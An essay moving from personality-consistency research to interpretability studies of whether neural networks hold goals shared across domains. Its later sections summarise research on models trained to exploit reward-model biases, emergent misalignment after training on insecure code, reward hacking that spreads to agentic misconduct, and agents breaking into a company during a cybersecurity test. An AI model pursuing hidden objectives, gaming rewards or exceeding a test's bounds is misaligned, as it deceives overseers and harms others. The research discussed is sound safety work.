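A low correlation doesn't show that each person behaves erratically. In *Personality and Social Psychology*, Krahe separates three things psychologists have called consistency. Absolute consistency means behaving the same way everywhere, which even defenders of traits don't expect. Relative consistency, which the correlations measure, means keeping one's rank among other people. Coherence means that a person's behaviour changes between situations in a way an observer could learn to predict.

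Relative consistency can be low even when half the people in a group never change. Suppose four children cheat once, twice, three times and four times in class, respectively. At athletics, the second and third cheat as often as in class, but the first cheats four times and the fourth cheats once. The correlation between the two settings is −0.8. If the first child always cheats more at athletics and the fourth always cheats more in class, all four are perfectly coherent.

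Mischel and Shoda proposed that each person has a characteristic profile of rules of the form "if this situation, then this behaviour", and that this profile is what stays stable in their personality. One child might become aggressive when an adult warns him and friendly when another child approaches him, while a second child might do the reverse.

The main evidence comes from a six-week summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Researchers observed each child for an average of 167 hours. Before this, they had asked children and staff to describe other children at the camp, and noted the circumstances they mentioned, such as being teased about wearing glasses. Two features mattered most in these descriptions: whether an encounter was pleasant, and whether it was with an adult or another child. The researchers used them to choose five situations:

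- another child teased, provoked or threatened the child
- an adult warned the child
- an adult excluded the child from an activity for a while
- another child made a friendly approach
- an adult praised the child

Nearly everybody is more aggressive when teased than when praised, so a raw profile would look stable even if the children were all alike. To remove this common pattern, the researchers compared each child with the others in the same situation. If $x_{is}$ is how often child $i$ showed the behaviour in situation $s$, the standardised score is

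$$z_{is} = \frac{x_{is} - m_s}{d_s},$$

where $m_s$ is the average for all the children in that situation and $d_s$ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much they differed. A child's five scores make up a profile. The researchers worked out each profile twice, from separate sets of occasions, and correlated the two versions.

Child 9 was more than two standard deviations above average in verbal aggression when an adult gave a warning, but below average when another child was friendly. The two versions of this profile correlated at 0.89. Child 28's aggression was highest, relative to the other children's, when another child made a friendly approach, and the two versions of that profile correlated at 0.49.

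If children differed only in how aggressive they were overall, and the rest was chance, these correlations would average zero. Shoda, Mischel and Wright published the actual averages in 1994:

| Behaviour | All five situations | The three unpleasant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | – | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Friendly or helpful talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

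(Physical aggression has no figure for all five situations because almost no child was ever violent after praise.) All the averages in the first column were statistically significant, but those for whining and friendly talk in the second column were not. On average, then, the children's aggression and compliance had a pattern that lasted through the summer. The pattern was far from exact, and for friendly talk it was weak. A correlation based on three or five points is only a rough guide to any one child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes the camp as a treatment camp, so its children may not have been typical.

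### From a profile to a goal

A profile consistently maps situations to behaviour, so it roughly describes a policy. Unlike an objective generator, it doesn't specify the child's aims, so it can't alone show that a child has one goal, or even several.

At least two explanations fit Child 9's profile in these two situations. The child may dislike being told what to do, which would account for the aggression after a warning and the calm when another child was friendly. Or the child may resent adults and, separately, enjoy company. An observer could try to distinguish these explanations by waiting to see how the child reacts to an order from another child. Resistance would support the first explanation, and compliance would support the second.

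Mischel and Shoda offer a way to look for consistent behavior across very different places. They distinguish a situation's nominal features, such as its location and the activity going on, from the psychological features that matter to the person in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who perceives criticism at both the bowling alley and the office, and defends himself the same way each time. People who know him in one place could make a fair guess at how he behaves in the other.

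Chess and football also share psychological features, such as being behind with little time left. We could record how often the woman takes risks in each game when she is ahead, level and behind, and compare the two patterns. If in both games she plays safe when ahead and takes risks when behind, and the contrast is much sharper than in other players, that similarity would be better evidence of a shared goal than her average boldness. It wouldn't be conclusive, because she might have learned the same habit separately in each game.

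The camp researchers took their categories from what the children and staff said before they tested the profiles, so they did not choose the categories to fit the results. But they tested the profiles in only one camp. A child who reacts aggressively to adults' warnings in the dining hall and at woodwork may take the same warnings quietly at home.

Mischel and Shoda's theory leaves open how general the goals behind a profile are. They explain profiles by five kinds of mental unit: how a person interprets situations, what she expects, what she feels, what she wants, and what she knows how to do. Her behaviour can change between situations while these units stay the same, because different situations activate different units. One unit could be a lasting wish to win that is active whenever there is an opponent, or a wish for checkmate that is active only at the board. The Stanford Encyclopedia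 notes that the model is likewise compatible with broad traits or with only narrow ones. It also quotes the psychologist John Johnson, who complained in 1999 that the model mostly renames desires, beliefs and abilities.

### Why traits are a poor guide to goals

Studies of traits are useful evidence of how much people's behaviour varies, but goals predict some of that variation. A player might attack in 20 per cent of the matches where her team is ahead near the end, and in 90 per cent of those where it is behind. A researcher measuring boldness would call her inconsistent, but anyone who knew she wanted to win would have expected roughly this pattern.

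The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar argued in 2004 that consistency depends on a person's own values, goals and plans, so conduct that looks inconsistent to an outsider can make sense to the person herself. This seems right, as long as the observer doesn't invent a new plan for her whenever she does something unexpected.

A goal can also persist when another one outweighs it. In a 1969 experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those who sat with a stranger who did nothing. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris used results like these to argue that most people lack broad virtues such as compassion. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver thought that people in such experiments were confused and afraid of embarrassment. If so, those who stayed in their seats may also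 have wanted to help but wanted even more to avoid looking foolish, though the experiment can't show how many did.

Correlations between people are also limited as evidence about goals because they measure differences. If all the players in a league wanted to win equally strongly, at football and at everything else, a study would have no differences in ambition to correlate. It could not find any relative consistency, even though every player had the same goal in every game.

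### Competing in different places

Some of Hartshorne and May's tests bear partly on the question of winning, since they gave children a chance to cheat in athletic contests and party games as well as in class. A child who exaggerates her results in a contest and changes her answers in a vocabulary test might want a good score both times. The modest connection between cheating at tests and cheating at games is evidence against a general wish among children to come out ahead even by cheating. It is much weaker evidence about whether they have a general wish to come out ahead, because an honest child may have that wish and never cheat.

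A better measure would be how hard someone tries when effort might change the result, for instance whether she keeps practising a stroke she can't yet play and keeps revising a sales pitch that has failed twice. The earlier calculation about chess and football helps interpret a correlation between two such measures. Under its assumptions, the correlation between trying hard at one game and trying hard at the other equals $q$, the probability that a player has one ambition covering both. If the correlation were 0.2, someone who tries hard at chess would have a 60 per cent chance of trying hard at football, instead of 50 per cent.

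This could be true because one player in five has the same ambition in both games, while the other players' ambitions in the two games are unrelated. A group average can therefore hide a few people whose goals stay the same across situations. Larsen's results give this idea some support, at least for everyday responses, because people who were more consistent across one pair of situations tended to be more consistent across others.

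Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested in 1974 that people who see themselves as consistent in a trait really are, and they found some evidence for this. In a larger study at Carleton College, researchers observed 63 students in places such as classrooms, dormitories and the library to see how conscientious they were. Students who called themselves consistent were no more consistent between situations than the others. But when Mischel and Shoda reanalyzed the data, they found that these students had more stable profiles, with an average correlation near 0.5, compared with a negligible correlation for the rest.

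The students may have been reporting something true about themselves that the researchers did not measure at first. If competitiveness works the same way, a woman who says she is competitive about everything may be right in the sense that she reacts predictably to each kind of contest, even if she cares much more about chess than about her sales figures.

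## Testing trained networks for a goal shared across domains

Researchers can try to test whether a neural network pursues the same goal in different domains, because they can record every number it computes, change some of those numbers while it runs, and compare what it does. Psychologists can watch and question a woman who calls herself competitive about everything, but they can't switch off her wish to win at chess on Friday and see whether she still chases the ball in a ball game on Saturday.

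### What a shared goal would look like inside a network

Suppose one network plays both chess and football. Training has fixed its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, such as a chess position.

Three findings would together be good evidence that one internal state serves as the network's goal in both chess and football. First, researchers can read out the state by the same method in both games. Second, changing the state changes the play in both games to suit the new goal. Third, the network relies on the state even when researchers aren't intervening.

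In the simplest case, the state is a direction in the activations of one layer of the network. Let $h$ be the vector of those activations and $v$ a unit vector in that direction. Then $v \cdot h$ measures how strongly the state is present. Researchers might find $v$ by comparing chess games that the network plays to win with games that it plays to lose. If $v \cdot h$ also separates football matches that it plays to win from those that it plays to lose, without further fitting, the first condition holds.

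To test the second condition, they could subtract a large multiple of $v$ from $h$. The network should then give away its pieces at chess and leave its goal open at football. Random blunders in both games would not count, since almost any damage produces those. For the third condition, they could remove the state by replacing $h$ with

$$h - (v \cdot h)\,v.$$

The network should still make legal moves but stop favouring winning ones. This is a separate test, because adding a large amount of some state can have effects that the state never has in normal use.

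The first condition requires the same method in both games because researchers could always combine two unrelated directions into one rule, just as they could build a function $U$ from unrelated objectives.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a similar condition for beliefs, which they call uniformity. If a language model has a single representation of truth, one decoding scheme should recover it whether a sentence is about cities or the sizes of numbers. If researchers have to reverse the scheme for some subjects, the reversed version counts as a different scheme.

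Uniformity comes in degrees, and even for truth the evidence is mixed. The same two researchers had earlier tested probes, small classifiers trained to detect a property from a network's activations. On one set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time, but their accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent once the set included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

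The philosopher David Chalmers adds that researchers have to identify a system's attitude as well as the topic. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes, wants and intends. His example begins with "Goal: I win this game of chess", followed by a judgement that moving the queen to f8 would probably win, and then the goal of making that move.

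It is hard to show that a network represents winning as a goal, because it could also represent winning as an expected or hypothetical outcome. A state that was active whenever the network was ahead in either of two games would be shared across them, but it might only be an estimate of the score.

Chalmers distinguishes information principles, which determine what a state represents by what it correlates with, from use principles, which determine this by the behaviour it drives. Probes rely mainly on information, and he doubts that they extend easily to goals. Researchers who train a probe to detect a piece on a square of a game board can check the board. To train a probe for goals, they would already need to know the network's goal on each occasion. They could instruct the network to win some games and lose others, but then the probe might detect only the instruction.

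### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that nobody can identify a network's beliefs or goals from its internal states alone. They apply this argument to Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions, which also require that a belief be accurate, fit with other beliefs and guide behaviour.

According to Friedman and Duede, a state could meet these conditions without being a belief. A barrister, for example, may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Her acceptance guides what she does, applies to many subjects and is fairly consistent. Philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief by changing the context, since a belief should stay the same when only the practical stakes change, but an acceptance may not.

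The same difficulty arises for goals. A state that drives good play at both chess and football might be a goal of winning, of obeying whoever set up the match, or of entertaining the crowd. No measurement of activations during ordinary matches would distinguish the three, because each would be active in both games and have the same effects. To tell them apart, researchers could ask the network to lose, or have it play with nobody watching.

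Friedman and Duede accept methods that examine a network's internals, but they think researchers should first study its behaviour in varied contexts. They borrow an example from neuroscience, where critics have said that nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. People first had to see that birds fly, and could then ask what feathers contribute.

They seem right that behaviour is needed to interpret a state, and two of the three conditions already involve it. Their objection adds the requirement that the rival interpretations make different predictions in the contexts used. But behaviour alone can't show whether one mechanism is at work in both games, and only internal evidence can settle that directly.

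### A network that looked for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an early search for a goal inside a network. The network was one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner.

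Researchers examined about 5,000 mazes, each with a square where the agent had to choose between the cheese and another destination. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4 per cent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances, such as the distance from that square to the cheese, was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The agent was more likely to choose cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps needed to reach it. They concluded that the agent had several goals and that the maze determined which one it pursued.

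A single goal with a trade-off would explain these figures about as well. A person who likes both cheese and a view might walk to whichever is nearer without her goals changing from one street to the next. The distances help predict the agent's choice, but they don't show whether it switches between two goals or weighs two attractions at once.

About halfway through the network, Mini and colleagues found 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high where the cheese was. The researchers then replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the point of choice changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

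The researchers could also redirect the agent by changing a single activation out of 32,768. Setting it to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, though less reliably when that part was far from the route to the top right corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the real cheese worked better still. The network must therefore have tracked the cheese in other ways that they had not found.

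Mini and colleagues believed they were the first to locate representations of a goal inside a trained network of this kind. But the representations they found seem closer to beliefs in Chalmers's sense. The channels represent where the cheese is, and editing them has much the same effect as moving it. A hungry woman who is told that the cheese is in the cellar will go there, but her goal hasn't changed. To change the agent's goal, the researchers would have had to make it avoid cheese, or look for something else, while it still correctly represented where the cheese was.

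### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes to study GPT-OSS-20B, the language model that navigated grids described in text. They first reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start with the goal, none of which should make the grid harder. These changes made no statistically significant difference to any measure of how well the model moved, so its success did not seem to depend on a fixed tendency such as heading for the top right.

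The model was less indifferent to objects that looked like goals. It picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. When a grid had two equally short paths and a pointless key on one of them, the model favoured the path with the key, picking it up 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from texts about games that keys lead to progress. If so, this general association competed with the goal in the prompt.

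The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason. The better type of probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position, but often also marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. The model represented the walls less accurately.

These rough maps help explain some of the model's mistakes. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong for the real grid would have been right for the grid the probe reconstructed. The model may have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. This explanation is only partial, since overall the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one.

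A different probe predicted the next ten moves. The probe got the first move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. But the accuracy of the probe for the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent after reasoning. The model's activations seem to shift from representing the surroundings to representing the next step. A state that serves as a goal might therefore be easy to read at first and harder to read soon after, even if the goal stays the same.

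The evidence that the model uses these states is weaker. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This altered the model's choices only when done in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing one layer at the places where the probes had worked had no effect. The researchers could read the goal's position there but could not use it to control the model, so the state met only the first of the two conditions.

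Each of these studies used only one kind of environment, as did the earlier attempts to infer goals from behaviour in mazes. To test for a goal as general as winning, researchers need tasks in which success looks completely different from one task to the next.

### One aim in recipes, code and poems

Language models make such tests easier because requests for a recipe and for a computer program both reach them as text. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) used this shared format to give a model one aim that takes many forms.

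Companies often train language models with a reward model, a second network that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. The researchers invented 52 biases and trained a language model on texts that attributed them to reward models. According to these texts, reward models give higher ratings to recipes with chocolate, computer code with a particular naming style, and poems that refer to themselves as poems. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, and afterwards it exploited the other five as well.

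The five held-out biases test the same thing as antichess did for the chess player. If a model had only learned 47 separate habits, nothing would lead it to adopt five more, but a model that aims for high scores from reward models, and has learned what they score highly, would adopt them without further training. This experiment comes about as close as any has to the example of the woman who reads the rules of a third game and starts trying to win it.

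A simpler tendency could produce the same result. The model might have learned to do whatever its training texts say AI systems are rewarded for, without aiming to get the reward. Researchers could test this by adding a text that says reward models no longer favour chocolate. A model that aims for reward should then leave chocolate out of its next cake recipe, while one that acts from habit, or that favours behaviour it has read about, might keep adding it.

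The researchers also analyzed the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Features that responded to text about the biases of reward models were also active when the model exploited a bias, for example when it put chocolate in a recipe. These features are not specific to cooking, which fits the claim that the same state operates in several domains.

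This kind of activity meets only the first condition. If such a feature serves as the goal, turning it down should remove the chocolate from the recipes and the self-reference from the poems, but leave the model able to write recipes and poems. Chalmers also mentions a feature in another language model that is active when the model flatters people. It might represent the goal of being sycophantic, but it might only mark a trait, since a person can flatter everyone she meets without having the idea of flattery.

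### Insecure code and praise for dictators

The researchers chose the aim in the experiment with reward models, but a common pattern can also appear across domains without anyone intending it. Betley and colleagues (2025) took language models that companies had already trained to be helpful and trained them further on 6,000 examples of computer code with security flaws. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code.

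Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance. When they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The code's apparent purpose therefore mattered, and the models had not simply learned a habit of writing bad code that spread to other subjects.

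There are at least three ways to explain the spread. The models may have acquired a goal, such as harming people, that takes one form in code and another in advice. They may have taken on a persona, a type of character whose manner shows in whatever they write. Or the training may have changed many separate habits at once. These explanations overlap, since a character can have goals, but they lead to different expectations:

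| Test | Shared goal of harm | Shared persona | Separate habits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open malice would put the victim on guard | hides it | may show it anyway | depends on the training examples |
| A dull, polite answer would do the most harm | gives that answer | may prefer a wicked one | depends on the training examples |
| Researchers remove one internal state | harm stops in every domain | wickedness stops in every domain | only some of it stops |

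The answers about dictators fit a persona better than a goal. A model with the goal of harming its users would do better to seem helpful until they had installed its code. Praising a dictator in reply to an idle question achieves almost nothing except making the user suspicious. A model playing a villain, however, would give such answers whether or not they served a plan. This isn't decisive, because a model could have a harmful goal and pursue it badly.

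Later studies have investigated whether a shared internal state is responsible. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare four models before and after harmful training. The training strengthened features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and to characters that people use to get around a model's safeguards. It weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

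Strengthening just one of these features in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. Adjusting features in the misaligned models brought the rate nearly back to normal. Both experiments support the second condition, and the return to near-normal behaviour is some evidence for the third. The features' names suggest a persona rather than a goal, because sarcasm is a manner and does not aim at any particular outcome. But researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so the names are interpretations.

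### Removing the persona

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before the model had any harmful training. The model processed the same answer twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Since only the instruction changed, the difference in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking.

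In each of four domains, including medicine and code, Nadaf summarised these differences by four directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions. If $U$ and $V$ hold the four directions for two of the domains, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{4}\,\lVert U^{\top} V \rVert^2,$$

which squares the cosines between the two sets of directions and adds them up. It is 1 if they span the same space. Two random sets would score about $4/5120$, or 0.0008. The average for the four domains was 0.513, more than 600 times higher. A similar contrast between styles of writing overlapped even more, at 0.801, so sharing between domains isn't peculiar to personas. Still, about 82 per cent of the directions that the personas had in common lay outside those that the styles had in common.

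Nadaf then tested whether these directions affect misalignment. After harmful training without intervention, 27.7 per cent of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When Nadaf removed the directions from the activations throughout training, none were. When the same number of random directions were removed instead, the rate was 27.5 per cent. Adding the directions to the original model, which had received no harmful training, caused misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of its answers. Adding a random direction of the same strength had no such effect.

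The results would be strong evidence for a state that drives behaviour in many domains if they held for other models, but Nadaf tested only one. Two findings also make the results harder to interpret. Removing the directions during training also stopped the model from learning the harmful behaviour it was supposed to learn, so the procedure may have left it unable to represent any bad character. And when Nadaf removed them from a model that was already misaligned, only 36 per cent of the misalignment went away, apparently because the model had other ways of producing it or because the removal was incomplete.

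The experiment also can't distinguish a persona from a goal. Nadaf found the directions by describing speakers as reckless or careful, so they were bound to relate to character. A test for a goal of harm could compare two speakers with the same reckless manner, one who wants to hurt the listener and one who wants to help.

### How far the effect reaches

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is any general state of this kind. They collected 822 questions that people had put to chatbots, all of which a model could answer harmfully. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each question was from the training examples. If $h_q$ holds the model's activations for a question and $\bar{h}$ is their average over the training examples, the distance is

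$$1 - \cos(h_q, \bar{h}).$$

After training, the models gave more harmful answers to closer questions. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, compared with −0.07 in the models without harmful training. The researchers had first averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, so the figures overstate how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, for the reason Epstein gave about averages of human behaviour.

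We should expect this gradual decline from habits that spread to similar questions, but it doesn't rule out a shared state. For example, a woman may want to win at everything and still feel that desire most strongly at games that remind her of chess.

Li and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing directions inside the models. For each misaligned model, they found the internal direction that best separated its misaligned answers from its good ones. In the language model Olmo, the directions after training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those after training on bad medical advice and on insecure code were practically unrelated (cosine −0.04).

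The researchers then tried to use one model's direction to correct the other. The medically trained model gave misaligned answers 4.5 per cent of the time. Removing its own direction reduced this to 1.3 per cent, but removing the code-trained model's direction from it raised the rate to 15.3 per cent. If a single state produced the misalignment in both models, a change that removes the misalignment from one should not increase it in the other.

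This seems to contradict Nadaf, who found that code shared its directions with the other domains. But Nadaf compared the domains in a model before harmful training, using instructions about the speaker's character. Nadaf also compared three models after harmful training and found very similar shifts in activations, but those models had been trained on medical, financial and sports advice, not code. Li and colleagues also found close agreement among models trained on advice. The disagreement is therefore mainly about code, which is also the most distant domain.

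The results could be reconciled if a model has a general representation of a reckless speaker, and different training data draw on it to different extents. Training on bad advice may strengthen this representation directly, while training on code may rely more on something particular to code. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that the rate of misalignment fell by about half on average when they rewrote advice as code and code as advice, keeping the content the same. If the models had learned a goal of harm, the format of the examples should have mattered less.

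Li and colleagues also argue against the idea of a persona, because models merely instructed to be evil did not show the same decline with distance. Their average correlation was −0.08, but the four models differed widely. The correlation was +0.69 in one and −0.66 in Olmo, about the same as after harmful training. So at least one model instructed to play an evil character did behave like a misaligned one in this respect.

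Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, give some support to an intermediate view. They found that misalignment is broad but uneven. They also found that harmful training shifted a model's activations in moderately to highly similar ways on the training examples and on unrelated questions. Separate habits would not obviously produce this similarity, and the behaviour would be more even if it came from a single state that was equally active everywhere.

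A model may have kept the tendency even if it behaves well on most questions. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes attempts to remove emergent misalignment, for example by mixing in harmless data or by training on it afterwards. It reports that the models then passed general tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the original training. An observer who had seen only the general tests would have concluded that the cause was gone, so Friedman and Duede's advice to vary the context applies here.

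### Cheating that spread

Betley and colleagues trained their models on a ready-made set of harmful examples. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in late 2025 that a similar spread can begin with reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores by exploiting flaws in its tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises the study as finding that the misalignment arose under realistic conditions and reached beyond the tasks where the model had learned to cheat. After further training to behave well, the model was safe in ordinary conversation but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent.

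A goal of getting high scores would explain why a model cheats at one task after another, as in the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. It is a weaker explanation for misconduct that earns no score, unless that misconduct helps the model get a higher score later.

Another result from the study fits the persona explanation better. When the researchers first trained the model on texts that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour, the wider misalignment disappeared. The texts changed what cheating implied about an assistant's character, without necessarily making high scores less attractive. The flawed code from the security course worked in much the same way, because writing it for that purpose no longer implied a bad character.

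The contrast between conversation and tasks also bears on whether a single state is responsible. The second round of training may have taught the model to behave well in conversation without changing what drove its behaviour elsewhere. Or the model may have had two sets of habits all along, and the training corrected only one. Researchers could find a state that predicts misconduct in agent tasks and strengthen it during a conversation. If the model then misbehaved, that would be evidence for a single state that the training had only suppressed in conversation.

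In both cases, a shared persona currently seems a more plausible explanation than a shared goal, and habits tied to the training data probably account for part of the effect. The hidden aim of pleasing reward models is a better candidate for a single goal, because the model used information about what would succeed to extend that aim to new cases.

Investigators of a real incident have to judge an agent's goal from whatever it happened to do. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

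## What arguments about AI alignment take from the answer

METR could study what OpenAI's agents had done, but people who argue about more capable future systems have no behaviour to study, so they reason from how training works. Several of their arguments assume that such a system will carry a goal from one environment into another, though some depend on this assumption more than others.

### Why training might favour a few simple objectives

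In the 2022 discussion, Wentworth argues that training is more likely to find a policy if the network can implement it in more ways. If a policy depends on only a few of the network's weights, the rest can take any values, so more of the possible settings implement it. A policy that needs 10 fewer bits than another is compatible with $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many settings. Wentworth thinks the same preference for compact policies explains why networks with more weights than they need can generalise at all.

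He concluded that training should produce general problem-solving rather than a stored list of good actions for every situation. He also thought that a system's values should come from a small set of simple things. He guessed that there were roughly a few tens of these for humans and probably fewer for trained networks, but he didn't claim to know what they would be. A system rewarded when someone smiles might come to pursue smiles, presses of the reward button, or something equally simple that accompanied reward throughout training.

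The person who opened the discussion had expected a collection of tendencies triggered by particular situations, such as telling a joke when someone is nearby. Wentworth thought compactness probably ruled this out.

The advocate of objective generators replied that a network could make the same saving with its objectives by storing the elements many of them share and combining these to suit the environment. For example, the short rule "go after whatever the opponent guards most closely" picks out the king in chess and the goal in football, and an agent that followed it skilfully would win many games of both.

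If the agent searches for ways to win, then on a golf course, which it has never seen, it will find out that the lowest score wins and try to use few strokes. If it has the guarding rule, it will look for something its opponent is protecting. Golfers don't defend anything on the course, so it may go after the opponent's bag. An agent with separate habits for chess and football might kick the ball.

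If training produces general problem-solving, we should expect competence in new environments, but we still don't know what goals the system will use it to pursue. We can't settle this by appealing to compactness until someone compares the size of a fixed objective with the size of a generator inside a real network.

One participant accepted the case for general problem-solving only for systems that train on a huge variety of tasks, because a system that only has to make people smile gains nothing from general search. The same participant knew of no explicit evidence that search with simple objectives is smaller than a collection of habits. Another participant argued that the order of learning matters. A new habit that earns ten times as much reward as an old one will replace it, but one that earns 1.1 times as much may never be used enough to do so. Training could then leave old habits in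 place even if a more compact policy exists.

### How goals might spread

Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, took a position between the two. He thought less intelligent systems would have tendencies tied to particular situations, but that in more intelligent systems these tendencies would merge into higher-level abstractions that correspond to large-scale goals. If he is right, we can infer little about the next generation of systems from finding only situation-specific tendencies in the one before it.

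His account of goals is two years older. In *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020), he separates what designers select a system to do well at from what the system itself wants. Insects contribute to complex societies by instinct, without understanding what they are contributing to. For a system to pursue goals of its own, Ngo thinks it needs six traits to some degree:

- self-awareness: it understands that it is part of the world and affects it
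- planning: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones
- consequentialism: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes
- scale: its choices depend on effects that are far away or far in the future
- coherence: it is united behind the plan it judges best
- flexibility: it adapts the plan as circumstances change

A system can have a lot of one trait and little of another. The general game players described earlier plan and compare outcomes, but they don't evaluate anything that happens after the last move. Ngo doesn't think intelligence brings these traits automatically. He can imagine a language model that answers questions no human can answer and has none of the six traits, because its training never selected for them. But he expects commercial pressure to build systems that have them, since such systems are more useful.

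According to Ngo, an agent can frame its goals in whatever concepts it has, so a goal generalizes to new circumstances as far as those concepts do. For example, agents that train against each other in a small domain might acquire the goal of outcompeting each other, which is very close to winning, and keep it when they operate on a very large scale. He also points out that some people try to influence the world centuries from now, although evolution never selected for that concern.

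This is a plausible way for tendencies to merge, but it doesn't determine what they merge into. An agent could group chess and football under "beating an opponent" or under "taking what somebody guards". A more intelligent agent may use more abstract concepts, but not necessarily the ones its designers had in mind. Ngo concedes that it looks intractably difficult to predict an agent's concepts and how they will generalise.

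*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) gives more exact definitions. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Such a goal is broadly scoped if it applies to "long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks, or unprecedented situations".

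Ngo and colleagues' main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, which suggests that it had learned some representation of obedience that worked across languages. They add that a network may be able to represent "follow instructions" more simply than "follow instructions in English", because the second goal contains an extra restriction. A bias towards simplicity could therefore make goals broader than the training required.

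The French example is weaker evidence for a goal than for a general habit. The model had probably seen a lot of French in its earlier training on ordinary text, so an instruction in French may have produced a similar internal state to one in English. A habit of complying would then carry over to French as well as a wish to obey would. To meet the definition, the model would also have to predict outcomes and choose between them, and its answers in French don't show that it does.

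Because the definition of broad scope uses "or", a goal can be broad across tasks without having a long horizon, or the reverse. A model that follows any instruction in any language may have a goal that covers only the answer it is writing, while a system with a single task, such as keeping one company's website online, may plan years ahead. InstructGPT is an example of breadth across tasks, but the paper's concerns about power depend mostly on goals with long horizons. Its evidence for those includes networks that solve longer versions of algorithmic problems than they saw in training, but being able to add longer numbers doesn't give a network goals about a more distant future.

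The paper's May 2025 revision still assumes that more capable policies will learn some broadly scoped goals. It allows that one policy may learn several, some matching human preferences and some conflicting with them.

### Values that stay tied to contexts

The expectation that started the 2022 discussion belongs to shard theory, a research programme. LessWrong's page *Shard Theory* defines a shard as a computation in a biological or artificial network that becomes active in particular contexts and steers behaviour. When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens the circuits behind it, so similar inputs are more likely to activate it again. On this view, the woman who plays both games might have one shard that responds to a chessboard and another to a ball.

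Shard theory is less opposed to Ngo's view than it sounds. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* repeats nine theses that the writer LawrenceC attributes to the theory, including that shards care about things in the agent's model of the world, that active shards bid for plans, and that "agentic shards will seize power". If one shard came to dominate, the agent would have something like the unified goal that Ngo expects. One critic complains that the theory's advocates are so busy rebutting the picture of a rational utility maximiser that they ignore how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. An advocate replied that they had got stuck and burned out, and had not yet confirmed some of their basic suspicions by experiment.

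The two sides do disagree about how much an agent's values depend on the path its training takes. Another of the nine theses is that they depend on it heavily. If compactness were all that mattered, training on the same tasks in a different order should produce the same values. Brown and Young's maze agents still favoured features of their first training goal after learning a second, which gives the shard view some support.

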